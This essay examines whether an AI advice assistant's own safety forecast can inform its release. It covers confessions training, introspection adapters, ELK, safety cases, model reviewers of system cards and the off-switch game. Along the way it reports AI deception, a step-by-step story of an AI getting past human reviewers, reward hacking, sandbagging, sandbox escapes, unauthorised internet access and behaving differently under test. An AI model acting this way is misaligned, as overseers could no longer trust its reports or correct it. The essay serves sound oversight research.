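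Asking again doesn't help much. Ten independent reassurances, each as weak as this one, would lower the estimated chance of danger to about 6.9%. But ten answers from one assistant come from the same training, so whatever made one false would probably make the others false too.

Nobody knows the real percentages, because nobody has a representative collection of dangerous systems to question. But a dangerous system could say it is safe for at least three reasons:

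1. Concealment: it has an aim that its developers would object to, and it hides this so that they will release it.
2. Recital: it repeats a description of itself that it learned in training.
3. Sincere error: it gives its best judgement, and the judgement is wrong.

Concealment demands the most of a system, which has to understand that its answer may affect the release and keep up the pretence under questioning. It doesn't need to be hostile to people, because it could pursue almost any aim more easily after release. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) note in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that models in stress tests have shown early signs of being able to deceive their developers strategically, and that training has not brought the rate of deception down to zero.

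An assistant can call itself safe just by repeating what it learned in training. Developers train assistants at length to play a helpful and harmless character, and the assistants learn how that character talks about itself. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, argue that a model tends to fall back on claims like "I am helpful and harmless" when somebody asks a general question about its behaviour. If later fine-tuning gives the model a dangerous habit, the model may go on making the same claim. The claim describes what the developers were aiming for, so a model can make it whether or not they succeeded.

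Sincere error can be quite ordinary, as with the assistant that treats flattery as support and counts the results as successes.

### An AI that deceives without noticing

In 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described a possibility he called deep deceptiveness. In his story, developers have trained an AI to stop any thought that leads towards deceiving them. The AI designs biology experiments and sends the instructions to a laboratory run by people.

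1. The AI notices that longer instructions bring longer delays. It estimates a chance of more than 1% that its next set, the longest yet, will block the laboratory for 200 years. In fact people are reading the long instructions and deciding whether to reject them. The AI doesn't remember any rejections, because its developers kept them out of its training.
2. It tries to work out what causes the delays. Whenever this leads towards thoughts about avoiding human review, its training shuts them down.
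3. A monitoring process inside the AI notices that the work keeps stalling. It uses a general technique for getting unstuck, which is to translate the problem into an abstract network of points and connections, like the ones the AI uses for strategy games.
4. Some of the points represent the human reviewers, and some of the numbers represent how carefully they check. But nothing in the abstract version looks like deception, so the AI's training doesn't interfere.
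5. The AI finds a solution in the network. It should send a dozen or so short requests first, and send the long one on a particular day of the week.

The AI now has a plan for getting past its reviewers, and none of the thoughts that led to it would have been identified as deceptive in training. If someone asked the AI then whether it was deceiving anyone, it could honestly say no.

Soares draws a different lesson from the story, in which the AI goes on to notice that it can't think normally about certain topics and sets out to fix this. He expects a capable AI to understand its own workings but not to care about reporting them. His main point is that the usefulness of deceiving people is a fact about the world. A good general problem-solver can discover this fact by combining harmless habits in new ways, even if its developers have trained away the obvious routes to it. He admits the details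 of the story are fanciful.

The main objection is that Soares's AI only flinches from certain thoughts and has no aim of being honest. An AI that wanted to be open with its operators would use the same problem-solving skills to look for ways its plans might mislead them. Soares's side replies that nobody knows how to give an AI such an aim reliably. Punishing it for deceptive thoughts may teach it only to flinch, or to avoid getting caught. That reply is fair, but it makes the story a warning about one way of training an AI, and doesn't show that an AI that really aimed at honesty would deceive people.

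### Asking a system to vouch for itself

The developers might ask the assistant whether its descriptions of itself are accurate. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought this sort of question was ridiculous. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, he compared using reason to prove that reason is reliable with asking a man whether he is honest, since the man will say yes whether or not he is.

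*Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) gave the problem its name. William Alston, an American philosopher, asked how we could show that our senses are reliable. The simplest way is to take a large sample of beliefs that people formed by looking, and count how many are true. But to check someone's belief that there is a goldfinch outside the window, you have to look out of the window, at a photograph or at an instrument reading, all of which require your own senses. Even if 97% of the beliefs turn out to be true, you had to trust the senses to show that they are reliable.

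The circle here is in how we come to know the premises, which is why Alston called it epistemic. Unlike ordinary circular reasoning, the argument doesn't include its conclusion among its premises. Alston argued that if we can reasonably believe our eyes without first proving that they are reliable, then a good track record can justify our trust in them. But he accepted that the argument can't persuade anyone who really doubts the conclusion, since that person will doubt the premises too. In later work, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he added that a believer in crystal balls could defend them with the same kind of argument.

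The encyclopedia also describes an example by Jonathan Vogel that is closer to the developers' situation. Roxanne has never checked whether her car's fuel gauge works. Whenever it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and counts the reading as correct. After many trips the gauge has a perfect record by her count, but she has learned nothing about whether it works. The developers would be doing the same if they asked the assistant to grade its own past self-reports without comparing those reports with its actual behavior.

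But Roxanne could put a dipstick in the tank, whereas nobody can check the senses without using them. For much of what they want to know, developers can likewise compare the assistant's reports with its measured behaviour. The circularity remains only where they have no independent measurement, such as for situations too rare to test or aims that a system would pursue only after release. Unfortunately, these are the cases where they would most like to rely on its reports. Asking a second copy of the same model doesn't solve the problem, since it may make the same mistakes.

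### Rewarding a system for admitting faults

A more promising idea is to train systems to report honestly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a small-scale attempt using a version of GPT-5 Thinking. The model answers the user as usual, then receives an instruction to produce a second output, called a confession. In it, the model lists everything the answer was supposed to do, including what the user only implied, and judges whether the answer did each one. It also lists any doubts or difficult judgement calls.

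In training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats on a task can therefore keep any reward it got by cheating and earn a further reward for admitting it.

The judge that scores the confessions makes mistakes, so the model could in principle learn to fool it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that telling the truth will usually be easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the tests. It will get more reward on average by cheating. If denying the cheating would also fool the judge half the time, confessing still gets more reward on average as long as the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time. The judge should find an honest confession easy to verify, because the model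 can point to the exact place where it cheated and the judge has only that to check.

They tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. In one task, the model had to write a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, in alternating sentences of 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences that didn't have that many words, and the judge got worse at noticing bad answers as training went on. The same judge also scored the confessions, but these became more accurate. By the end, the model nearly always admitted that its word counts were wrong.

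The result supports the argument, but a fault in word count is very easy to check. If the assistant confessed that its kind replies would slowly cut a user off from her friends, the judge could not confirm this from the conversation and might score the confession no higher than a denial. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect honesty about faults the judge cannot check.

Across a range of tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the average rate of false negatives was 4.4%. OpenAI defines a false negative as the model breaking its instructions and then not confessing. The 4.4% appears to be a share of all answers, including those with nothing to confess. If so, the share of faults that the model failed to report must be higher. It would be 22%, for example, if the model broke its instructions in 20% of answers.

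Almost all the missed faults came from real confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. This suggests that few of the missed faults were deliberately hidden, but also that confessions do little to reveal sincere errors. Barak and colleagues add that a model might answer honestly about the faults people ask about but omit those they didn't know to ask about. Confessions also cover only past behavior. The assistant's developers could collect one after each of 10,000 test conversations and get a useful list of broken rules, but they would still have to predict from it what would happen over the next year.

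It is less clear that the training makes a dishonest model honest. OpenAI's researchers have said that GPT-5 Thinking already confessed quite well before the training, and that they found no deliberate omissions in those confessions either. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more thorough reports. After training, for instance, the model was more likely to say its bad behaviour broke a specific instruction, and less likely to say it was unsure whether it had misbehaved.

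Researchers at Anthropic trained models to admit to their lies, then tested them in five new settings, three of which used models they had trained to lie. The average rate of honest answers rose from 27% to 52%. But setting up a separate output reserved for the truth worked no better than training the assistant to be more honest in general. A model that had learned to lie about something in its ordinary answers often told the same lie in the separate output.

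### Getting models to describe hidden behaviour

Confessions work best when a model can identify what it did wrong. A hidden behaviour is harder to uncover, because it appears only under particular conditions and the model's answers don't reveal it by default. For example, an assistant might give sound medical advice to everyone except people who mention a certain drug, and ordinary tests could easily miss this.

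Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models can sometimes describe habits they picked up in fine-tuning, even ones the training examples never stated. But in *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this ability unreliable in models that haven't been trained for it. Kutsyk and Zieliński cite later work by Wang and colleagues showing that the ability is much weaker when the behaviour depends on a narrow trigger, the case that matters most for rare harms.

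Shenoy and colleagues tried to strengthen the ability through training. They took hundreds of copies of the same Llama model and gave each a different known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks or adding errors when asked to correct spelling. They then trained one small add-on, called an introspection adapter, that made each copy describe its own behaviour when asked. A second round of training rewarded accurate descriptions over invented ones. Developers can attach the finished adapter to a new model and ask it the same questions.

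For the hardest test, other researchers had trained 56 models to have concerning behaviours, such as secretly promoting a country's interests, and not to confess to them. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. With the adapter, at least one guess was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next best tool. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

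These successes are evidence that some false reassurance is recital, because the models already had the information and a small change was enough to bring it out. In a smaller Qwen model, a very simple adapter that changed only one layer achieved 69% of the full version's performance. Adapters also worked better on larger models. On behaviours similar to those in the training set, the rate of correct reports rose from 38% for the smallest Qwen model to 77% for the largest. Without an adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size.

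The adapter was less successful with a model that researchers had trained to exploit the flaws of reward models, the programs that score answers during training. Of the model's 52 related habits, its descriptions of itself mentioned only two without the adapter and 16 with it. They never mentioned the aim behind all the habits, which was to get high scores from reward models. This is a serious gap for an assistant's developers, because a list of odd habits may look harmless to someone who doesn't know what they are for.

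The adapter also has trouble reporting behaviour that a model had from the start. In two cases, its reports were correct 22% and 26% of the time when researchers added the behaviour after training the adapter, but only 8% and 10% of the time when the model they used to train the adapter already had the behaviour. The developers could therefore miss a dangerous tendency that their assistant acquired early in its training.

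Invented reports are a bigger problem. Shenoy and colleagues warn that when a model has none of the behaviours the adapter was trained on, the adapter still tends to describe behaviours from its training set. They also tested it on two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests. Ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify these models reliably. With the adapter, the two models described some kind of sandbagging in 33% of their answers, but similar models that weren't sandbagging also did so in 15.8% of theirs.

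If the developers think there is a 10% chance that their assistant is sandbagging, then at those rates one admission would raise their estimate to about 19%, and one answer without an admission would lower it to about 8%. Admissions were strong evidence in the earlier example because safe systems hardly ever made them. An adapter gets more admissions from models that have something to hide, but it also gets them from models that don't, so each admission is weaker evidence.

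Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the introspection adapter on eight new models and compared it with their own method. Seven had implanted behaviours, and the eighth was a control without any. One of the seven switched to French when it saw a secret code. Another had learned to add poison to fish recipes, and then also gave dangerous advice on other subjects when a prompt mentioned the sea.

Their method compares the model's activations on its fine-tuning data with its activations on ordinary prompts. The average difference should correspond to whatever the fine-tuning taught the model. They then train an adapter that keeps this difference active while the model answers questions about itself, so that the learned behaviour influences the answer more than the model's stock description of itself does. The training also stops the model from acting out the behaviour, such as replying in French, when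 it should be describing it.

The researchers asked each model 100 general questions, five times each, and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers described the right behaviour.

| | Introspection adapter | Kutsyk and Zieliński's method |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a correct report, average of eight models | 39% | 66% |
| Answers that invented a behaviour | 59% | 29% |
| What it needs | Hundreds of other models with known behaviours | The fine-tuning data of the model under test |

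The introspection adapter's accuracy varied widely between models. It succeeded on every question for a model that inserted French phrases into its replies, and on none for the model that switched to French completely. When it failed like this, nearly every answer confidently described a behaviour the model didn't have. An auditor who didn't already know how the models behaved couldn't have used the tone of the answers to tell the two cases apart.

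The newer method found something in all eight cases, and its reports didn't only repeat the training data. When Kutsyk and Zieliński applied it at different points in the French-switching model's training, correct reports were rare until the model had learned the behaviour, then rose sharply. Some reports also went beyond the training examples. A model trained only on false answers to trivia questions correctly described itself as tending to say untrue things in general. An automatic judge counted 420 such general reports in 500 answers, but independent raters agreed with only about 30% of these classifications.

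Even models that correctly reported a behaviour often named the wrong trigger. A model might correctly say that it switches to French, but wrongly say that it does so when a user greets it in Spanish. Developers worried about a rare danger would then watch for the wrong situation. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested their method only on behaviours that came from fine-tuning on examples, but dangerous behaviour can also come from training by reward.

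### A reporter that learns what people believe

All these methods depend on somebody or something judging whether a report is correct. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described what can go wrong when the judges know less than the system. ARC called the problem "eliciting latent knowledge", meaning getting an AI to report what it knows when people can't check.

*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains ARC's main example. An AI guards a diamond in a vault, using sensors and traps too complicated for people to follow. People watch through a camera and reward the AI whenever the diamond still seems to be there. A thief then takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the lens. The screen still shows a diamond, but the AI's internal model of the vault may include the information that it is gone.

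The owners therefore add a "reporter", a second output that draws on the same internal model and answers questions such as whether the diamond is safe. They train it on cases people have labelled. They want this training to produce a direct translator, which reports what the AI's internal model contains, but it might produce a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the screen would believe and gives that as its answer.

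| What happened | Label from people watching | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief took it in plain view | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief took it and covered the lens with a photo | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

The reporters give identical answers in the first two cases, so no amount of training on such cases will favour the translator. If a case like the third gets into the training data, people will label it wrongly, so training will favour the simulator.

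ARC considered about a dozen solutions and found none fully satisfactory. One is to have a clever operator stage thefts that fool other people, and label them correctly. This would rule out a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but the reporter could learn to simulate the operator instead, and it would still be wrong about any trick the operator couldn't think of. Another is to favour the simpler reporter. The AI has already worked out where the diamond is, so translating that one fact should be simpler than simulating a whole human mind. But if the AI represents the vault atom by atom, the translation might be more complicated than the simulation.

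ARC's *ELK prize results* gives an honourable mention to a proposal to compare pairs of situations that look the same on camera, one with the diamond and one without. A human simulator has to give the same answer to both, so the owners could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also pass that test by basing its answers on something other than the diamond.

The assistant's developers judge how users are doing from evidence such as ratings and interviews. A reporter trained on those judgements may learn to say that users are better off whenever the developers would think so, even when they are wrong. It would probably have approved the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, as OpenAI did at first. Confessions carry the same risk, since the judge rewards answers that appear honest. Barak and colleagues' argument assumes that the truth is usually the easiest answer to get past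 the judge. That seems likely for word counts, but much less likely for people's welfare over a year.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a simpler example. Developers train an AI to describe the weather from a written report. They can check what it says about rain and temperature, but they have no record of whether the sun was shining, so their feedback can't directly correct what it says about sunshine. The paper counts an AI as honest if it accurately reports its beliefs about all three. An honest AI can still be mistaken about the sunshine, so even a complete solution to the problem of eliciting its beliefs would not remove its sincere errors.

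Researchers have started to test remedies on real models. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) argues that the gap between what models know and what they say already exists in practice. For example, models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and researchers have found signs of the truth in models' activations without using labelled examples. Its method trains a model under evaluators of varying quality, each labelled with its quality, and then asks the model to behave as it would under an ideal evaluator. This is a clever use of the model's knowledge of what better judges would notice, but the model might instead learn what people imagine an ideal evaluator would say.

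### Telling a lie from a mistake

To test these methods, researchers need examples in which they know that a model lied, and these are hard to get. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed the examples researchers have used to test lie detectors for AI, and found that many can be explained without assuming that the model lied.

Some apparent deceptions look more like reflexes. A dog that whines at the door may have learned only that whining gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner will believe. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice may be similar. The models with hidden behaviours, which other researchers trained not to confess, may also have learned only to give a certain kind of answer. If so, a method's success on them is weak evidence that it would work on a system that is hiding something for a reason.

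Other examples may be role-play. In one test, a model plays a secret service agent whose facility has had a security breach, and the president asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, but also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. The test counts this as a lie. When Smith and colleagues asked the same model who would write prompts like the test's, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

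A prompt can also change what a model seems to believe. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. A model that calls itself Qwen after the first instruction is making a false statement, but it may not be lying.

Researchers can sometimes tell that a model is being deceptive because its written reasoning includes an intention to mislead someone. Smith and colleagues think this method is sound for current models when the intention is explicit. But the method would count a model as honest if it deceived people without writing down its intention, and a lie detector tested only on cases where the intention was written down might miss that deception too.

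## What part can a system's own forecast play in deciding whether to release it?

The advice assistant's developers have to decide whether to release it without a reliable way to tell when it is lying. In industries where one mistake can kill many people, companies justify such decisions with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of offshore oil platforms in British waters have had to write them since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

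A safety case for the assistant might start with the claim that the assistant will seriously harm fewer than 100 of its ten million users in a year. The developers would support this with narrower claims, for example that the assistant very rarely recommends a dangerous dose and that a filter stops most of the replies that do. Each claim needs its own evidence, so a critic can see what the conclusion depends on. The assistant's own forecast could be part of that evidence if the developers had good reason to rely on it.

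### Relying on an AI adviser

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe. Developers can argue that the system isn't capable of causing one, that their controls would stop it, or that it is trustworthy even though it could do great harm. The fourth kind, deference, relies on the judgement of credible AI advisers. Clymer and colleagues thought it would become relevant if AI systems became much more powerful.

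Deference isn't foolish in itself. Airline passengers rely on engineers they have never met to decide whether an aircraft is fit to fly. But somebody has checked the engineers' training and record, and the engineers aren't the aircraft. For developers to rely on an AI adviser in the same way, at least four things have to be true:

1. The adviser is competent, meaning that it judges questions like this one at least as well as the people it would replace.
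2. It is honest about what it concludes.
3. It is independent, so that its mistakes and aims aren't tied to those of the system it is judging.
4. The developers can establish all this without taking the adviser's word for it.

An assistant that judges itself can't be independent, since any mistaken standard or hidden aim behind its advice will also affect its verdict on that advice. The developers are also trying to find out whether it is honest. They can test how well it predicts common events, but nobody has a record of its forecasts of disasters. The self-prediction studies also give little reason to think it would forecast better than an outside analyst.

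Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the new model and its tests, reports that Mythos 5.1's most frequent concern in interviews about its circumstances was whether its self-reports were valid. Mythos 5.1 often noted that it might answer positively only because it was trained to.

A separate adviser, such as another company's model, could do better. It would have different post-training and nothing obvious to gain from the release, though it would have learned from much of the same internet text. The developers would then need a safety case for the adviser too. They could make one without relying on yet another adviser if this one is easier to trust than the assistant, for example because it can't take any actions and has a long record of judgements that people have checked. Clymer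 returned to the subject in a 2025 essay, *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, about when developers could hand safety work over to AI agents.

### What Anthropic asks its models

Anthropic already publishes models' comments on its safety assessments. Its *System Card* (May 2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes how the company had Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, review a near-final draft of the alignment section. Anthropic asked whether the draft misrepresented the staff's discussion of the assessment or left out important concerns. Mythos Preview could read many of the company's internal Slack channels, including most of that discussion.

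Opus 4.8 therefore didn't review itself. The reviewer compared a document with the records behind it, much as an auditor would, and wasn't asked to forecast what Opus 4.8 would do to its users. This kind of comparison suits a language model much better than forecasting does, because the model has the evidence in front of it and staff can check each criticism.

Mythos Preview judged the draft card "broadly accurate and candid" and found gaps but no false statements. During training, Opus 4.8 had increasingly speculated about how its answers would be graded. Anthropic had concluded that this didn't affect the model's outward behaviour, but Mythos Preview pointed out that no evaluation specifically tested for training-gaming, which roughly means behaving well to score well. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally report better measurements, and published the card without them.

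The review had no formal power over the release. Anthropic described it as an experimental source of additional assurance. Under the company's process, subject experts write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risks, also left the decision to people. A group of staff advised the company's leaders, and no step gave weight to a model's assessment of itself.

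Even as an audit, the review wasn't fully independent. Anthropic chose, trained and prompted the reviewer. It also had to tell Mythos Preview to avoid earlier reviews of this kind, because without that instruction the model found the review of the previous system card and produced a very similar one. A developer that requests a new review for each release could easily get the same opinion every time.

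The September card for Mythos 5.1 had a different reviewer, Claude Mythos 5, which also found the draft accurate but had reservations about what the draft left out. One reservation concerned an outside tester's discovery that Fable 5.1 had read files outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The reviewer noted that staff had grouped this incident with two other worrying observations, which the card covered only in general terms. Anthropic replied that it needed a third party's permission to describe those two.

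The tester had also found that Fable 5, the more heavily safeguarded counterpart of Mythos 5, had used the same exploit earlier. So the reviewer drew attention to a fault that a closely related model shared. This counts in favour of such reviews, although the reviewer didn't have to discover the fault, which was already in the records.

Mythos 5 had also reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of the risks from all its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it worked for 24 minutes with access to Slack, internal documents and the company's code. It first declared that it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It then called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports", and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about its models'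 alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that some would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time.

Outside reviewers would have struggled to make some of these criticisms. The research organisation METR reviewed one section of the same assessment, and its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that the reviewers worked only from the internal version of the document. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though the reviewers report that it redacted nothing and that their conclusions didn't change. Developers could reasonably use both kinds of review, since the model saw more of the evidence and the human reviewers were more independent of the company.

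A reviewer that compares a draft with internal records can find only what somebody has recorded. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons didn't run on its platforms for human feedback, where contractors had about 133 million exchanges with its models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging. Anthropic's first risk report, in February 2026, didn't cover these platforms. If a model had checked the draft against the company's Slack messages, it would probably have missed the gap, as the staff did. When staff later examined the riskiest conversations, they found no clearly concerning misuse.

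### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's published estimate of the risk from misaligned models stayed at "very low" for most of a year, until the company raised it to "low" in August 2026. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that models' own misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". The Opus 4.8 card still gave it as very low in May 2026, though higher than before Mythos Preview.

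The reason was how models had behaved in tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside company had built the test environment and accidentally connected it to the internet. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during another cybersecurity test, in which the testers had deliberately given it internet access. In all these tests, the models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards.

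Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident from the faulty environment, one that the company's first search had missed. In all four, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A model could therefore have sincerely predicted that it would never break into a real company's computers, and then done so believing the target was imaginary. A system's forecast of how it would act in a given situation can be no more reliable than its ability to recognise that situation when it occurs.

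The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised the rating because it had become less certain, and that it wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". The new rating therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic had found its models to be more dangerous than it thought. Mythos 5's review disclosed that senior staff had argued on both sides.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has much the same form as a safety case. It argues for eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to get around oversight without anyone noticing), that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected, and that the report considers enough of the ways a disaster could happen. None of the eight is about what the models say about themselves, but several depend on the company noticing bad behaviour when it occurs. The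 blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that Anthropic had run a test about 141,000 times with unintended access to the internet and hadn't noticed until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

He also pointed out that nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" and "medium", and said he would lean towards "medium". Without definitions, the disagreement is hard to settle, and only a catastrophe could show which rating was right. The assistant's developers should ask both their staff and the assistant for probabilities, because words like "low" can't be scored.

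### A system that lets people decide

The developers might not need a verdict from the assistant if it had a reason to leave the decision to them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) studies when an AI system would have such a reason. A robot has a plan but is uncertain how good it is for a person. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for that person. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person decide whether to allow it or switch the robot off.

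Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0.

| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out the plan | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 | −2 |
| Switch off | | 0 |
| Let a perfect judge decide | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |
| Let a judge decide who errs 20% of the time | 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 | 3.2 |

The person's decision is valuable because it contains information that the robot lacks. Let U be the plan's value to the person. A perfect judge allows the plan only when U is positive, so letting that judge decide is worth E[max(U, 0)], the average value after replacing every bad outcome with zero. This can't be less than max(E[U], 0), the best the robot can do by itself.

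The robot also has no reason to mislead the judge. If it persuaded a perfect judge to allow the plan every time, it would lower the expected value from 6 to −2. By the same reasoning, an assistant that wanted what was best for its users, and was unsure whether its release would be good for them, would give the developers its honest forecast and let them decide whether to release it.

This incentive disappears if the system is confident enough. Let p be the system's probability that the plan is good, and suppose the judge errs 20% of the time. Acting is then worth 30p − 20 and deferring is worth 12p − 4, so the system will act without deferring if p is above about 89%. Suppose the true probability is 80%, but the system overrates itself by 15 points and puts it at 95%. By its estimate, acting is worth 8.5 and deferring 7.4, so it acts. At the true probability, acting is worth 4 and deferring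 5.6. The studies of self-prediction found that models' descriptions of their own behaviour tend to be too favourable, which is the kind of error that would make a system stop deferring.

The system's model of people may also be wrong. A system that is 80% sure of its plan will defer to a judge who errs 20% of the time. If it wrongly estimates that the judge errs 40% of the time, it acts without deferring, because its expected payoff is 4 from acting and only 3.2 from deferring. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) shows that programmers can cause a similar failure by giving a system a mistaken model of what people might value. An order to shut down may then give the system no useful information, and so no reason to obey.

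Sometimes the system would be right to think that people judge badly. With the original plan, deferring to a judge who errs with probability e has an expected value of 6 − 14e. That is worse than switching off if e is above about 43%, and for a judge who tosses a coin it is −1. The developers have to judge a year's effects on ten million people, and they might not do much better than chance. The kind of error also matters. If a judge is wrong 20% of the time overall but only ever rejects good plans, deferring is worth 4. If all the errors consist of allowing bad plans, it is worth 2. A company that is eager to launch will tend to err by allowing bad plans.

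The most serious problem is that the game assumes the robot wants what is best for the person. An assistant that gained from being released, regardless of what happened to its users, would have no use for the developers' information and a strong reason to influence their decision. The game describes how developers would like a system to reason and gives them a reason to build systems that stay uncertain about what people want, but they can't use it to check whether they have built such a system.

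### Rules for using the answer

The assistant's forecast can still be useful if the developers decide in advance what they will do with it. They should investigate an admission of danger but not treat a denial as clearance, since an admission is usually much stronger evidence than a denial. Mythos 5's criticisms of Anthropic's drafts were useful in this way because each identified something staff could check.

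Anthropic knows of some simple ways to disable its monitoring of its own models. In the August report, extracted by thezvi, it notes that Mythos 5 and other models didn't mention these when asked to guess the monitoring's most important weaknesses. This is some evidence that the models don't know about them, but a model that planned to use a weakness wouldn't mention it either.

Most of the work of following up admissions goes into false alarms. Suppose the developers ask the assistant about 500 possible faults, and it has ten of them. It admits to six of the ten, and wrongly admits to 5% of the other 490. The developers have about 31 leads to investigate, and only six are real. If each takes a researcher two days, that is about 62 days of work, and four faults remain hidden. The developers also have to resist training the assistant until it stops making admissions, because the faults could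 remain. And a company in a hurry has a reason not to ask, since the assistant's answers can delay a release but can't by themselves justify one.

The developers should also score the assistant's predictions on cases they can check, such as how many testers will follow its advice. They would compare its score with that of a simple baseline, such as the rates for the previous version. If the assistant doesn't beat the baseline, its forecasts add no useful information.

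Checking the assistant's forecasts takes a lot of data, and far more for rare events. If a gap of two standard errors counts as reliable, it takes about 900 cases to reliably distinguish a 10% chance from a 12% chance. It takes about 4,000 cases to distinguish one in 1,000 from two in 1,000, and about four million to distinguish one in a million from two in a million. So the developers can realistically check its forecasts of common events, but have to guess whether its skill extends to rare ones.

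Developers can also check the forecast by putting the same questions to other models and looking first at where the answers disagree. Agreement is less informative because models can make the same mistake, especially if they come from one company. The September card reports that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. Using a rival company's model avoids some of this bias, but the developers would have to share their confidential test results with it.

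Direct tests should count for more than any model's opinion, and they require more resources than any other check. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. Anthropic found no other case as serious, but it relied on one of its own models to read most of the evidence about the others.

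Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Opus 4.8 very consistently rated transcripts of real use inside Anthropic as more realistic than most test transcripts. Thezvi describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by any means. This version cheated significantly less on impossible programming tasks when the prompt described them as a test for cheating, and it often wrote in its reasoning that not cheating was the desired behaviour. Developers therefore have to make their tests realistic, perhaps by using real conversations, which raises privacy problems.

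Realistic tests can also cause harm. The four incidents in the faulty environment happened because testers wanted to know what the models could do without their safeguards, and the models broke into other people's systems.
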